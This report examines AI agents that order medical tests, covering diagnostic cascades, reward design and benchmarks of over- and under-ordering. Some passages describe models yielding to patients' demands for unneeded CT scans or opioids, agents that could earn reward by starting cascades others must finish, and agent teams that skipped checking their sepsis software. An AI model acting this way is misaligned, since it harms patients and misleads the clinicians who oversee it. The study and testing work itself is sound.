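A more sensitive scan can lead to many more follow-up services. In *Downstream Mammary and Extramammary Cascade Services and Spending*, Ganguli, Keating and colleagues (2022) matched 9,208 commercially insured women who had a screening breast MRI with 9,208 similar women who had a mammogram. Over the next six months, the MRI group had 39 more breast-related events per 100 women, including 17 procedures and 13 visits. They also had about 20 more events per 100 women, mostly visits, related to other parts of the body, because a breast MRI can show abnormalities in nearby organs such as the liver.

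The MRI group's follow-on care cost $564 more per woman for breast findings and $42 more for other findings. Cost-effectiveness studies of breast MRI had left out the costs of findings outside the breast.

Women who get breast MRIs might use more health care in general than women who get mammograms. To check, Ganguli and colleagues counted knee X-rays, which a breast MRI is very unlikely to lead to. The rates were almost identical, at 4.2 per 100 women after MRI and 4.3 after mammography. This makes a general difference in health care use less likely, but the MRI group could still have had a higher risk of breast cancer that the claims data didn't capture.

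### Which cascades help

A cascade can save a life, but claims data can't show which ones do. A claim records a service and its price, but usually not the test result or whether the patient benefited, so a scan that finds a treatable lung cancer looks much like one that finds a harmless cyst. The MRI group had three more new breast diagnoses per 100 women. Some of those may have been dangerous cancers found in time, and others may have been overdiagnosed. In the ScreenTrustMRI trial, MRI greatly reduced late detections among women an AI tool had rated high-risk, so a cascade can be worthwhile when the first test goes to the right people.

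Claims data also miss many harms. The cataract study didn't capture new prescriptions, complications or anxiety, and it excluded patients whose operation was cancelled because of an abnormal ECG.

The internists' survey fills part of this gap, although it relies on memory and only 45% of eligible doctors responded. Nearly all the internists had seen cascades that found nothing important, and 91% had also seen at least one that found something important and treatable. Fruitless cascades were more frequent, with 31% of internists seeing one at least monthly and 15% seeing a useful one that often. Most (87%) said cascades had harmed their patients, usually through distress, the burden of treatment or cost, though 16% reported physical harm. Even among cascades that found something important, 82% harmed the patient or the doctor. An agent's designers should therefore weigh the harms of useful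 cascades against their benefits.

### Delays for other patients

Extra testing can also harm people who weren't tested, because they need the same scanners and specialists. The best evidence comes from England, where the NHS-Galleri trial offered people a yearly blood test for signs of many cancers. Eight of England's 21 cancer regions took part. *Cancer Diagnostic Delay Rates Associated With a Population-Based Screening Trial* (2026), published in JAMA, compared those eight regions with the other 13, using 1.9 million referrals for suspected head and neck, lung, or upper gastrointestinal cancer. A delay meant that a patient waited more than 28 days to find out whether they had cancer.

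In the trial's first six months, the delay rate rose from 28.6% to 29.6% in participating regions and fell from 28.9% to 26.3% elsewhere. After adjustment, the trial was associated with a 3.4-point increase, or 34 more delayed patients per 1,000 referrals. The gap was 4.8 points in the next six months and was no longer statistically significant after that. Referrals also rose more in the participating regions at first, which is consistent with follow-up of positive blood tests taking up appointments.

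Most of the gap comes from improvement in the other regions, so the conclusion depends on whether the participating regions would have improved as much without the trial. Nobody assigned regions at random, and the study measured waiting times rather than deaths or cancer stage. It describes the increase as modest and unlikely to have materially affected how the trial's main findings are interpreted. In its first full results, NHS-Galleri reported fewer diagnoses of the most advanced cancers but no reduction in late-stage cancers overall.

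epocrates' *Multicancer blood test rollout linked to slight diagnostic lag* (2026) advises health systems that adopt these tests to plan for extra demand. The same advice applies to a hospital that switches on an ordering agent. The charts of the patients it tests wouldn't reveal the delay, because the people who wait longer are often somebody else's patients.

### The arithmetic of a cascade

Suppose each order triggers m further orders on average. The first order leads to m orders, those lead to m × m more, and so on. If m is below 1, the total, including the first order, is:

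total orders = 1 + m + m² + m³ + … = 1 / (1 − m)

| Further orders per order (m) | Total orders | Total if m rises by 0.1 |
|---|---|---|
| 0.2 | 1.25 | 1.43 |
| 0.5 | 2 | 2.5 |
| 0.8 | 5 | 10 |

If m is the average number of further orders that each order directly leads to, a small increase in m adds many more orders when m is already high. Raising m from 0.2 to 0.3 increases the expected total, including the first order, from 1.25 to about 1.43, while raising it from 0.8 to 0.9 increases the total from 5 to 10. If m reaches 1, the expected total has no limit.

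The human studies suggest that m is low. The higher estimate from the cataract study was 8 extra tests per 100 ECGs, or 1.08 tests in total per ECG, which implies an m of about 0.07. The 36 extra breast-related services per 100 women after breast MRI imply an m of about 0.26, beyond whatever follows a mammogram. Individual cases vary a lot around these averages. Among people who had an ECG before cataract surgery, the odds of a possible cascade were 42% higher at ages 75–84 than at 66–74, and 26% higher if a cardiac specialist rather than a primary care doctor performed the ECG.

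An agent could have a higher m than doctors. When doctors order tests, the cascade often stops because a patient misses an appointment or the doctor decides that a borderline result can wait. Some of those lapses are dangerous, but others end a pointless cascade. An agent that follows up every abnormal result would prevent both kinds. This is an inference from how people order, and the size of the effect would depend on the agent.

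### When one agent's finding triggers another agent

A hospital may use several agents, each with a narrow job. Suppose a laboratory agent orders blood tests when a scan looks abnormal, and an imaging agent orders scans when a blood test looks abnormal. If each scan triggers a blood tests on average, and each blood test triggers b scans, then one initial scan leads to:

total orders = (1 + a) / (1 − a × b)

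If a and b are both 0.8, the total is five orders. Neither agent follows up its own orders, so an auditor who checked each agent separately could conclude that neither causes cascades. Suppose the laboratory agent ordered 1.25 tests per scan and the imaging agent ordered 0.8 scans per test. Each scan would then lead to one more scan on average, and the expected total would have no limit, even though each agent could give a sensible reason for every order.

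Someone has to check the chain as a whole, and some evidence suggests that agents in teams check less. *Aligning AI Teams* (Srinivasan, Matthews and colleagues, 2026) compared single agents with teams of a manager and eight programmers, all running on Anthropic's Claude models. In one task, they wrote software to decide which intensive-care patients to treat for sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection. The instructions asked them to catch at least 95% of cases and keep the average cost per patient to $1,000 or less. No software could do both on the test patients, because treating 27 of the 28 patients who had sepsis, and nobody else, would cost an average of $1,445 per patient.

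The teams' software caught a smaller share of sepsis cases than the single agent's software did. The gap was 59 percentage points with Mythos Preview, the most capable model tested. It was about 35 points with two other models and only 1 to 5 points with the remaining two.

Records of the agents' work suggest that the teams may have done worse because they were less likely to test the finished software on real data, to notice that it was missing patients and to try to fix it when they did notice. Across all five models, single agents led by an average of 24 points, and adjusting for these three behaviours reduced the lead to 4. This is a correlation, and the AI model that labelled the behaviours had access to each run's outcome, which may have influenced its labels. In a second task, building a news recommender, the behaviours consistently explained part of the gap for only one of the five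 models.

Neither having the agents review each other's work nor giving them a group chat reliably helped. In the most reliable remedy, the manager wrote a safety specification for the whole system, and one agent took responsibility for meeting it, with permission to change any part of the work.

The teams in this experiment saved money but missed sick patients, so the experiment doesn't show that teams order too much. But the same failure could also lead to overuse. If each agent checks only that its own order follows from the last result, perhaps nobody will ask whether the patient needed any of the orders. A hospital that links several agents should make one person or agent responsible for each patient's whole chain of orders, with the power to cancel any of them.

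### Charging the first order for what follows

The expected cost of a cascade can be worked out backwards from its last step:

full cost of a step = its own cost + chance of the next step × full cost of the next step

In the worked example, a false positive did 5 points of harm. The ECG cascade shows how such a number could be calculated. Suppose that, for a healthy patient, a catheterisation does 24 points of harm, including its risks, a scan alone does 2, and a visit to the cardiologist alone does 1. A quarter of the scans lead to a catheterisation, so a scan's total expected harm is 2 + 0.25 × 24 = 8 points. Half of the visits lead to a scan, so a visit's total expected harm is 1 + 0.5 × 8 = 5 points.

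If a developer counted only the visit, the harm of a false positive would be 1 point, and the test threshold would fall from 1.05% to 0.63%. The agent would test everyone whose risk lies between those figures, although testing would do them more harm than good on average.

The agent's training reward should count each cost only once. If the same agent places the later orders and is scored on the whole case, the reward already includes their costs. If training stops at the first result, or if doctors or other agents place the later orders, the developer should add the expected follow-on cost to the cost of the first order. Otherwise, the agent could get the full reward for starting cascades of orders that others have to finish.

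The surcharge should vary by test, because ECGs at wellness visits led to extra care and thyroid tests did not. It should be based on comparisons with similar untested patients, since counting all care after a test would include care that patients would have had anyway. Ganguli and colleagues suggest in the wellness-visit study that hospitals could build cascade rates into the tools that guide doctors' orders, and an agent could use the same rates. When scanners are fully booked, the surcharge should also cover the harm of making another patient wait.

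### Where to place stopping points

Cascades are easiest to stop before the first test is ordered. The internists' survey suggests that they can seem inevitable once a doctor has seen an incidental finding. A test threshold that includes follow-on costs can prevent many cascades without anyone reviewing individual orders.

After an abnormal result, the best place for a stop depends on how much reviewing the hospital can afford. Suppose a reviewer in the ECG example correctly cancels half of the orders for healthy patients and none of those for ill ones. For every 1,000 ECGs, a single stop would have these effects:

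| Stop placed before | Orders to review | Healthy patients spared the step | Points saved | Points saved per review |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cardiologist visit | 109 | 50 | 248 | 2.3 |
| Scan | 59 | 25 | 198 | 3.4 |
| Catheterisation | 22 | 6 | 149 | 6.8 |

An early stop saves more in total but less per review than a late one. If a review takes 3 points' worth of a clinician's time, a stop before the visit loses more than it saves, while a stop before the catheterisation is clearly worthwhile. Real reviewers will also mistakenly cancel some orders for ill patients. Each mistake could lose up to 100 points in this example, so two could wipe out the savings from the catheterisation stop.

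Advice printed with the test result can also stop a cascade. Two-thirds of the surveyed internists thought evidence-based next steps on laboratory and radiology reports would help, more than chose any other option. But Ganguli and colleagues warn in the survey that guidelines sometimes lead doctors to follow up more often than they otherwise would. Advice for an agent should therefore list findings that need no follow-up as well as those that do.

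When several agents are involved, the handover between them is a natural place to stop a chain of orders. An incidental finding should go to whoever is responsible for the patient and should not directly trigger another agent's order, unless it signals an emergency such as a tear in the aorta. The software should also log which order triggered each later one. Researchers who use insurance claims have to infer these links, but a hospital with this log could measure m directly and pause any chain that passes a set length.

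## Testing the agent for overuse before it goes live

A hospital can learn a lot about what an agent tends to order by running it on simulated cases before using it with patients. Since 2025, several research groups have built evaluations that run AI models on recorded or invented patient cases, and some gave the same cases to human clinicians.

### How a simulated work-up runs

The test software starts from a real patient's record and hides everything the doctors learned after the patient arrived. The agent sees a short opening description and then chooses what to order. Each order returns the recorded result and adds its price to a running bill. The case ends when the agent decides to stop and gives its diagnosis. Ordinary exam questions can't detect overuse because they give all the results at the start, so the agent has nothing to order.

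*Diagnosing Before the Answer* (Wu, Yang and colleagues, 2026) describes EDBench-CP, a test built from 9,302 emergency visits for chest pain at a Boston hospital. The agent can take a history, examine the patient and check vital signs for free. An ECG costs $15, a chest X-ray $33, a blood draw $45, and a CT angiogram (a scan of the blood vessels) $281. The agent can take at most 20 steps, and the last must be a diagnosis.

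One patient is a 55-year-old man with a racing heart and three weeks of chest pain when he walks. The model Qwen3.8-27B first ordered an ECG, which didn't show the most urgent kind of heart attack. It then ordered blood tests. The troponin was normal, but the D-dimer was four times the upper limit, so the model investigated the lungs instead of the heart and ordered a CT angiogram, which showed clots. It stopped there with the right diagnosis and a bill of $341.

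Wu and colleagues also list a longer route through the same case, with a chest X-ray, two more blood draws and a heart ultrasound. It costs $661 and leads to the same diagnosis. A test of the agent that ends at the diagnosis will undervalue orders that guide treatment. In this simulation the ultrasound only adds to the bill, although in a real hospital it could show how badly the clots were straining the heart.

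### Tests that nobody took

An agent will sometimes order a test that the original doctors did not, so the record has no result. In that case, EDBench-CP returns a message that no result is available, but still charges for the order. Nori, Daswani and colleagues (2025), in *Sequential Diagnosis with Language Models*, tried a similar reply in early trials of their simulation, SDBench. They dropped it because it could suggest to the agent that the request was off track, which discouraged sensible routes that the original doctors hadn't taken. SDBench now uses a language model to write a plausible result that fits the rest of the case. Physicians who reviewed 508 of its replies, both real and invented, flagged only eight as possible problems.

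Both methods probably understate the harm of a needless test. A missing result can't raise a false alarm, and an invented result that fits the case will rarely include an unrelated lump on an adrenal gland. The agent is charged for the test but rarely sets off a cascade of follow-up tests. A better simulation would copy the error rates of real tests. If a test wrongly flags 10% of healthy people, one in ten needless orders should come back abnormal, and the agent should have to decide how to respond.

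Charging for missing results also affects how agents rank on cost. When Wu and colleagues recalculated the bills without those charges, one model moved from ninth cheapest of ten to third, and another fell from third to last. A hospital should therefore report the cost both with and without them.

### MIRA and the trouble with past orders

*Towards autonomous medical artificial intelligence agents* (Ferber, Hilgers and colleagues, Nature, June 2026) tested MIRA, an agent that works inside a simulated hospital record. MIRA questions a simulated patient, orders tests and scans, prescribes drugs, requests surgery and admits the patient. It has more than 85,000 options across eleven tools, according to The Decoder's *AI systems rival doctors in new Nature studies*. The cases were emergency patients with one of eight diagnoses, such as appendicitis or pneumonia. The main comparison was with four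 board-certified physicians (Topol, *Agentic AI Comes to Medicine*).

MIRA requested about 51% of the blood tests in the original records, compared with about 28% for the board-certified physicians, though MIRA ordered imaging sparingly. The higher blood-test figure suggests overuse but doesn't prove it, because it measures only the share of recorded tests that MIRA also ordered. An agent that ordered every test in the catalogue would score 100%. Using the records as the standard also assumes that the original doctors' orders were correct.

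That second assumption is doubtful. Zhi and colleagues found that 43.9% of tests at first evaluations were not indicated. If the same was true of the recorded tests, an agent that ordered every needed test and no others would score 56%. MIRA's 51% could then be close to ideal, or it could include many of the unneeded tests. The physicians' 28% would mean that they skipped at least half of the needed tests.

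Kather, the paper's corresponding author, acknowledges in its supplement that the recorded steps are only one of many valid routes to a diagnosis. Some laboratory values may come from routine panels. Doctors may have chosen between an ultrasound and a CT scan based on what was available, and may have acted on things they noticed but never wrote down. Scoring an agent against such a record can penalise it for taking a better route.

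The paper's peer review file contains several similar objections. The first version claimed that the agent minimised unnecessary diagnostics, and compared it with four residents and two specialists, who requested 34.6% of the recorded blood tests. One referee replied that the agent might simply have a lower threshold for testing, which could lead to overuse and incidental findings in a real hospital. Another objected that the score for procedures didn't penalise extra requests. The agent had requested 52.8% of the relevant procedures and the physicians 37.0%. Referees also noted that every patient in the data had needed admission, and asked how the agent would handle patients who didn't.

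The published version deals with part of this. It adds the board-certified physicians and tables of precision, the share of requests that match the record. Precision falls when an agent makes extra requests, but it is still measured against the record. Kather addresses that problem by using the physicians as the baseline, since they worked in the same simulation under the same limits as MIRA. This is fairer to the agent, but it shows only whether MIRA orders more than a few doctors did in an unfamiliar setting. The objection about admitted patients seems to stand, because the supplement still lists 574 cases, the same number as the first version, and describes a workflow that ends with MIRA admitting the patient.

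### What ten models spent on chest pain

Wu and colleagues ran ten open-weight models, which anyone can download, on 400 of their chest-pain cases. In 139 of these, the diagnosis was time-critical, such as a heart attack or a clot in the lung. Another AI model graded each answer from 1 to 5 against the discharge diagnosis, using a rubric that the researchers had adjusted to match a physician's ratings. A time-critical case with a grade of 1 or 2 counted as a dangerous miss. These are the results for five of the ten:

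| Model | Average grade | Median cost | Time-critical diagnoses missed | Orders that returned no result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.8-27B | 3.33 | $105 | 30.2% | 11.4% |
| Qwen3.6-35B-A3B | 3.25 | $374 | 24.5% | 20.9% |
| Hulu-Med-30A3 | 3.08 | $420 | 25.9% | 60.2% |
| gpt-oss-20b | 2.91 | $425 | 37.4% | 32.6% |
| Lingshu-32B | 2.73 | $326 | 45.3% | 33.2% |

The ten models had median costs of $105 to $425 and missed 24% to 45% of time-critical diagnoses. Qwen3.8-27B had the best average grade and the lowest cost, but it was right in only about half of the cases. The test did not include the strongest commercial models, so the results are more informative about the method than about the best agent a hospital could buy today.

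Spending more did not make the models more accurate. Ordering every test in a patient's record once would cost $608 on average. Six of the ten models spent between $500 and $610, and all six got fewer than half of the cases right. They spent this much even though they had been instructed not to order everything and the software showed them the running bill.

The bills also varied little with the illness. Across the ten models, the median bill was $374 for patients with a clot in the lung and $341 for patients whose chest pain never got a specific explanation. Some similarity is reasonable, because both groups arrive with the same complaint and doctors have to rule out the same dangers. But it could also mean that the models run a fixed set of tests on nearly everyone.

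The cheapest model, Qwen3.8-27B, missed 42 of the 139 time-critical diagnoses. Qwen3.6-35B-A3B missed 34, a difference that could be due to chance, and spent roughly $240 more per patient. If the difference in missed diagnoses is real, the extra spending comes to about $12,000 for each additional dangerous condition caught, which many hospitals would gladly pay.

One of Qwen3.8-27B's missed diagnoses shows that a low bill can result from underuse. The patient was on dialysis and had a troponin level 39 times the upper limit. The model attributed this to kidney failure, which can raise troponin for long periods. It wrote that a further rise would decide the question, but never ordered the second $45 blood draw. The patient was having a heart attack, but the model diagnosed chest pain unrelated to the heart, for a total bill of $93.

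Wu and colleagues also gave the cases to four emergency physicians in China, who completed 307 of them to a usable standard. The physicians spent a median of $613 and were right 36.8% of the time. On the same cases, Qwen3.8-27B spent $105 and was right 57.0% of the time. The physicians were reading machine translations, and their hospitals normally scan early because scans are cheap and quick to get. In the MIRA study, doctors ordered fewer blood tests than the agent, but here they spent nearly six times as much as the agent. A claim that an agent "orders less than a doctor" therefore means little unless we know which doctors it was compared with.

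### How much of the bill a model can drop

SDBench gives the clearest evidence that a model can order far more than it needs. Nori and colleagues at Microsoft built the benchmark from 304 difficult cases published in the New England Journal of Medicine. They compared physicians, OpenAI's o3 with a simple prompt, and MAI-DxO, a system in which one model plays a panel of five doctors. One doctor argues for cheaper tests, and another looks for evidence against the leading diagnosis. In some versions, the panel can also cancel tests after seeing what they would cost. The last column of the table below divides the cost by the share of correct diagnoses.

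| Diagnosed by | Correct | Average cost per case | Cost per correct diagnosis |
|---|---|---|---|
| Physicians | 19.9% | $2,963 | about $14,900 |
| o3 with a simple prompt | 78.6% | $7,850 | about $10,000 |
| MAI-DxO with a budget | 79.9% | $2,396 | about $3,000 |
| MAI-DxO without a budget | 81.9% | $4,735 | about $5,800 |
| Several MAI-DxO panels combined | 85.5% | $7,184 | about $8,400 |

When given a budget, MAI-DxO spent 69% less than o3 alone with no loss of accuracy, using the same underlying model. In one case, a patient in hospital for alcohol withdrawal had drunk hand sanitiser. o3 alone suspected a reaction to antibiotics, ordered a brain MRI and a recording of brain activity, spent $3,431, and reached the wrong diagnosis. MAI-DxO asked the patient about hand sanitiser before ordering any tests, confirmed that the patient had drunk it with a targeted test, and spent $795.

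Some of the waste came from the simple prompt, which had instructions for o3 to ask enough questions and order enough tests to reach a diagnosis but didn't mention cost. A hospital should test an agent with the exact instructions it will have in service, since a few sentences can change the bill this much.

At the top end, going from the budgeted version to the combined panels did raise accuracy by 5.6 percentage points, but it cost $4,788 more per case, or about $85,500 for each additional correct diagnosis. Whether that is overuse depends on how much a correct diagnosis helps the patient, which SDBench doesn't measure.

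The physicians' low score reflects less badly on them than it seems to, because they were generalists working on cases that the journal chose for their difficulty, and the researchers barred them from using search engines and reference works. They also attempted only the 56 most recent cases. For testing overuse, the bigger weakness is that SDBench includes no healthy patients and none with a harmless complaint, so Nori and colleagues could not measure false positives.

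### Patients who need nothing

In 2024, Williams and colleagues at the University of California, San Francisco, found that GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 recommended admission, scans and antibiotics too often for emergency patients. Those models are long out of date, but newer tests have found similar problems in some of their successors.

In *Sense and Sensitivity*, a September study led from MIT, Gourabathina, Zhang and colleagues (2026) asked five models whether each patient could manage at home, whether they needed to see a clinician, and whether they needed a test or referral. An answer counted as correct if it matched the majority view of three physicians. Most of the models recommended unneeded care more often than physicians did, though GPT-4o was more accurate overall, with 91.7% of its answers correct against the physicians' 90.5%. All five models were much weaker than the best current models.

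Overall accuracy can hide a tendency to over-order. Llama-3.3-70B was right 89.5% of the time on whether a patient needed a visit, but a model that gave every patient the more common answer would have scored about 84–86%. The average of Llama's accuracy on the "yes" cases and its accuracy on the "no" cases was only 68.6%, so it must have got nearly all of the more common cases right and under 40% of the rarer ones, presumably the patients who could stay at home.

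Small changes in wording also shifted the models' advice. Gourabathina and colleagues rewrote cases to change the patient's gender or tone, for example by adding "really" to a complaint about sore arms. In cases where the physicians' majority view stayed the same, accuracy fell by 3.6 percentage points for GPT-4o, 13.0 for Qwen2.5-32B and 14.2 for DeepSeek-R1-32B, while the physicians' accuracy barely changed. An agent built on such a model might order a scan because of how a patient writes.

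Patients can also ask for something they don't need. *SycoEval-EM* (Peng, Wang and colleagues, 2026) tested 19 models with a simulated patient who pressed for an unneeded CT scan, antibiotic or opioid over ten rounds of conversation. Although their instructions included the relevant guideline, the models agreed to 44.0% of requests for CT scans, 37.9% for antibiotics and 27.2% for opioids. It made little difference whether the patient expressed fear, cited a study or kept insisting.

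The averages combine very different results. Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Grok-3-mini never gave in, and Mistral Medium 3.1 always did. GPT-5 refused every request for an opioid or an antibiotic but agreed to 52% of the CT scans. Peng and colleagues suggest that the text models learn from describes the dangers of opioids vividly, while the harms of an unneeded scan are delayed and spread out. A hospital that tested GPT-5 only on opioid requests would have missed its tendency to agree to unneeded CT scans.

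Peng and colleagues ran the test in October 2025, when some of the models were already old. They scored what a model agreed to in conversation, not orders placed in a record system. The right answer was always to refuse, so a model that turned down every patient, including those with a brain haemorrhage, would have earned a perfect score.

GPAgentBench-2K includes both patients who need a specialist and patients who don't, so it can measure missed referrals as well as needless ones. Chen and colleagues built it from 2,428 real visits to general practitioners and tested 16 models on 485 of them. Claude Sonnet 4.6 referred only 13.4% of the patients a general practitioner could have managed, but it missed 77.1% of those who needed a referral. Kimi K2.6 missed far fewer necessary referrals (40.3%) but needlessly referred 71.8% of the patients a general practitioner could have managed. Claude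 Opus 4.7 gave the most accurate diagnoses but missed 67.2% of the necessary referrals. So these models don't all err towards doing more, and a hospital can't predict from an agent's diagnostic accuracy whether it will refer too often or too rarely.

The main evidence on the other side is a Wharton School study, *Evaluating LLMs for Dynamic, Multimodal Clinical Decision-Making* (Meincke, Terwiesch and Huchzermeier, 2026). It connected Gemini 2.5 Pro to a training simulator in which the patient can get worse while the user thinks. The study compared 60 runs of the model on each of four cases with 14,691 runs by medical students and one run per case by an expert physician. Although the study did not tune the model to spend less, the model ordered the most informative tests first, its assessment changed less with each further result, and its confidence was fairly well calibrated. The model completed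 cases at least as often as the students did.

This is evidence against the idea that a model without a price for tests will order them indiscriminately. It is weaker evidence about when the model stops, because an agent can order the best tests first and still order too many. In the simplest case, a diabetic woman with low blood sugar at home, the model averaged 12.7 actions, including questions and examinations, and the expert took six. The study also can't show what the model would order for someone who was well, because all four patients were ill.

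### A test protocol

None of these tests covers everything a hospital needs, but parts of them can be combined. The first addition should be a large group of patients for whom the agent should order nothing. A hospital can find them in its own records, among people who went home without tests and were still well three months later. Some should have symptoms that sound alarming. The set also needs seriously ill patients whose opening descriptions are similar to those of the patients who need nothing, because otherwise an agent could pass by never ordering anything.

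A panel of clinicians should judge whether each order was acceptable, instead of checking it against the original record. They should see only the information the agent had when it placed the order, not the result or the outcome, and they should be free to accept more than one approach. This also partly solves the problem of tests that were never done, because the panel can judge whether an order was reasonable without knowing what the test would have shown.

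A useful test set will contain far more illness than a real clinic does, and this can reverse the ranking of two agents. Suppose that agent A places needless orders for 40% of healthy patients and misses 5% of ill ones, while agent B places them for 10% and misses 20%. As in the earlier worked example, a needless test loses 1 point and a missed case loses 100. For every 1,000 patients:

| Patients | Agent | Needless orders | Missed cases | Points lost |
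|---|---|---|---|---|
| Half are ill (test set) | A | 200 | 25 | 2,700 |
| Half are ill (test set) | B | 50 | 100 | 10,050 |
| 1% are ill (clinic) | A | 396 | 0.5 | 446 |
| 1% are ill (clinic) | B | 99 | 2 | 299 |

Agent A looks far better on the test set, but agent B would do less harm in the clinic. The hospital should measure the two error rates separately and combine them using the proportion of its own patients who are ill. Agent B still misses four times as many cases as agent A, and the hospital may decide that no reduction in testing makes up for that.

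Every order should carry a price that includes the cost of the follow-on care it tends to cause. It helps to run the cases once with the prices visible to the agent and once with them hidden. When it sees the prices, a good agent would drop orders for healthy patients and keep those for ill ones. The agent's bill can also be compared with those of two hypothetical agents, one that orders nothing and one that orders everything. If its bill is close to that of the second, as it was for six of the models in EDBench-CP, the agent is hardly selective.

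The simulated patients should press the agent both to order too much and to order too little. For each patient who demands an unneeded CT scan for a migraine, there should be another who asks in the same words but needs the scan because the headache came on suddenly. Others should play down serious symptoms. GPAgentBench-2K already includes simulated patients who are overanxious and others who minimise their symptoms to please the doctor. Each case should also appear in several wordings, and any change in the agent's orders that clinicians wouldn't make counts as an error. A model can refuse unneeded opioids but still order unneeded scans, so the hospital needs separate results for each kind of order it plans to allow.

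Testers should count repeated orders separately. In EDBench-CP, Hulu-Med-30A3 kept ordering tests after the software had replied that no result existed, and 84% of its spending went on results it never got. In a live hospital, the same fault could mean drawing a patient's blood repeatedly. But penalizing every repeat would be a mistake, because the change between two troponin results often reveals a heart attack. In the heart attacks that the models failed to diagnose, they typically looked at one troponin result when three were available. Clinicians should mark which repeats had a reason. The simulation also has to store later results, unlike MIRA's, which returns only the earliest measurement of each kind.

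The hospital should also run each case several times. Meincke and colleagues found that their agent took different steps on different runs of the same case, even from identical starting conditions. If an agent orders a needless scan in one run out of five, testing the case only once will usually miss the problem.

Every table of results should report missed disease alongside overuse, for each group of patients and each kind of order. The test needs enough patients for these rates to be meaningful. An agent that missed none of 139 time-critical diagnoses could still have a true miss rate of about 2%, and a measured rate of 24.5% on that many patients could reflect a true rate anywhere from about 17% to 32%. Dangerous misses are easy to recognise. When Wu and colleagues had a physician and two versions of their AI judge grade the same 400 answers, the share counted as correct varied by up to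 12.5 percentage points between graders, but the dangerous-miss rate varied by only 2.2 points.

Some of the hospital's clinicians should work through a sample of the cases in the same software. The scoring has to allow for how people write orders. In the first version of the MIRA study, the agent matched 94.6% of patients' existing medications and the physicians matched 5.1%, largely because physicians wrote "continue home meds" and the software counted that as no match. A scoring error like this in a test for overuse could make an agent look restrained or wasteful for reasons unrelated to its judgement.

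An agent that passes is ready for a trial with real patients, which is needed because no simulation can show whether its orders help them. If it fails, the developer may need to change the training reward or the instructions, and the hospital should then repeat the test with cases the developer hasn't seen. The hospital should also repeat the test whenever the underlying model changes, even if the new model is more capable. In Peng and colleagues' study, GPT-5 mini complied with 46.7% of requests for unneeded care, compared with 9.3% for the older and smaller GPT-4.1 nano.

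## Having a person approve the orders

The obvious safeguard against an agent that orders too much is to require a clinician to approve its orders, which is the middle authority level. Most of the evidence on whether approval filters out unneeded orders comes from studies of AI advice to clinicians. The best direct evidence on agents comes from programming, where people approve a coding agent's commands before they run.

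Approval can work only if the reviewer has time to think, information that doesn't come from the agent, and a real option to refuse. The option to refuse is easy to lose. Penda Health, a chain of clinics in Nairobi, considered having an AI tool check each decision as the patient left for the laboratory or pharmacy. Korom, Kiptinness and colleagues (2025) report in *AI-based Clinical Decision Support for Primary Care* that by then the clinician had often told the patient what would happen next, and found it awkward to take that back. Doctors would face the same problem if an agent told patients about a scan before a doctor had approved it.

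### What a weak filter does

Suppose an agent queues 100 orders, of which 60 are useful and 40 are unneeded. A reviewer approves 95% of the useful ones (57) and 85% of the others (34). Of the 91 orders that go through, 37% are unneeded, compared with 40% before the review. The arithmetic is the same as for a diagnostic test:

odds that an approved order is unneeded = odds before review × (approval rate for unneeded orders / approval rate for useful orders)

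The approval rates for needed and unneeded orders affect the share of approved orders that are unneeded only through their ratio. If a reviewer approved half as many orders of each kind, half as many would go through, but 37% of them would still be unneeded.

This review stops six unneeded orders and three useful ones. The reviewer spends two minutes on each order, or 33 minutes for each unneeded order stopped. If refusing a useful order does more than twice as much harm as approving an unneeded one, the hospital would do better without the review.

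### The Nigerian clinics

*Does LLM Assistance Improve Healthcare Delivery?* (Abaluck, Pless and colleagues, 2026) is the closest real measurement of such a filter. The study covered 660 patient visits at two clinics in Kano, Nigeria. A community health worker with three years of training examined each patient and wrote a care plan. A language model commented on the plan, and the health worker could then revise it. A physician examined and treated the same patient separately, and later rated both versions of the plan without being told which was which. A software error spoiled the blinding for early patients, so the ratings cover about 450 visits. The researchers also offered laboratory tests for malaria, urinary infection and anaemia to patients with relevant symptoms.

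The model suggested an average of 3.75 changes per patient, and the health workers rejected about two thirds of them, including most of the good suggestions as well as most of the bad ones. They followed 37% of the suggestions that would have brought the plan closer to the physician's and 34% of those that would have moved it further away. For laboratory tests, the figures were 48% and 45%. The ratio of the two overall rates is 0.90, almost the same as in the invented example.

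| Condition | Patients with a negative test, before AI feedback | After AI feedback | In the physician's plan | Change in positive tests |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Malaria | 52.2% | 48.3% | 22.4% | −1 |
| Urinary infection | 7.1% | 10.7% | 3.1% | +1 |
| Anaemia | 8.2% | 13.4% | 3.6% | +1 |

Negative tests here include tests planned for patients who had no relevant symptoms. The feedback led to 22 fewer negative malaria tests, but 13 more negative tests for urinary infection and 23 more for anaemia, with no significant improvement in detection. The physicians judged 0.102 planned tests per patient to be of little clinical use with the feedback, compared with 0.080 without it. The model had instructions to avoid low-value care.

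The one lost malaria case was due to human error. The model's advice was to confirm a positive malaria test before treating, but the health worker deleted the test and kept the drug.

The added tests may not have been overuse. The urinary infection tests cost about 50 cents each, so the 15 extra ones came to about $7.50, and they found one more positive result. The health workers and the physicians each failed to test 45 of the 49 patients with anaemia, which is substantial underuse. But the model was poor at choosing whom to test. Only one of its 27 extra anaemia tests was positive, whereas testing eligible patients at random would have found about three. The numbers are so small that this difference could be due to chance.

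In some ways, the conditions favoured good review. The health workers had seen the patient and written their own plan first, and they had learned in training that the model could be wrong. They weren't placing actual orders, so no patient was pressing them for a test. Their limited expertise was probably a weakness, since they had much less training than the physicians. The study is also limited because it treats the physician's plan as correct and relies on another AI model, GPT-5, to determine which suggestions the health workers had followed.

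The health workers noticed little of this. They said the model helped them provide better care in 95% of visits and reported an error in only 0.5%. Yet in the exit survey, 56% agreed that the model's feedback had contained errors. Abaluck and colleagues suspect that the health workers reported few errors during visits because each report required a written explanation.

### Why reviewers of the notes were more impressed

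Three academic physicians also reviewed the plans for 59 patients, using only the written notes. They found errors in 63% of the original plans and 48% of the revised ones. The on-site physicians, rating the same plans, saw almost no change (93% and 90%). The researchers picked these patients because the on-site physician had found serious problems or a large difference between the two plans, so the percentages don't represent all the patients in the study.

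The disagreement seems to come mainly from patients with uncontrolled high blood pressure. The model prompted the health workers to do more about it, and the academic physicians rated this more highly than the on-site physicians did. The academic physicians may have been right, since they had more training and untreated high blood pressure causes damage over years. Or the on-site physicians may have known from talking to the patient that the extra treatment wouldn't work or wasn't what the patient had come for.

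A clinician who approves an agent's orders from a screen is in the same position as the academic physicians. A plan can look thorough in the notes and still be wrong for the patient, and the notes may not contain the information that would reveal the mistake.

### The Kenyan studies

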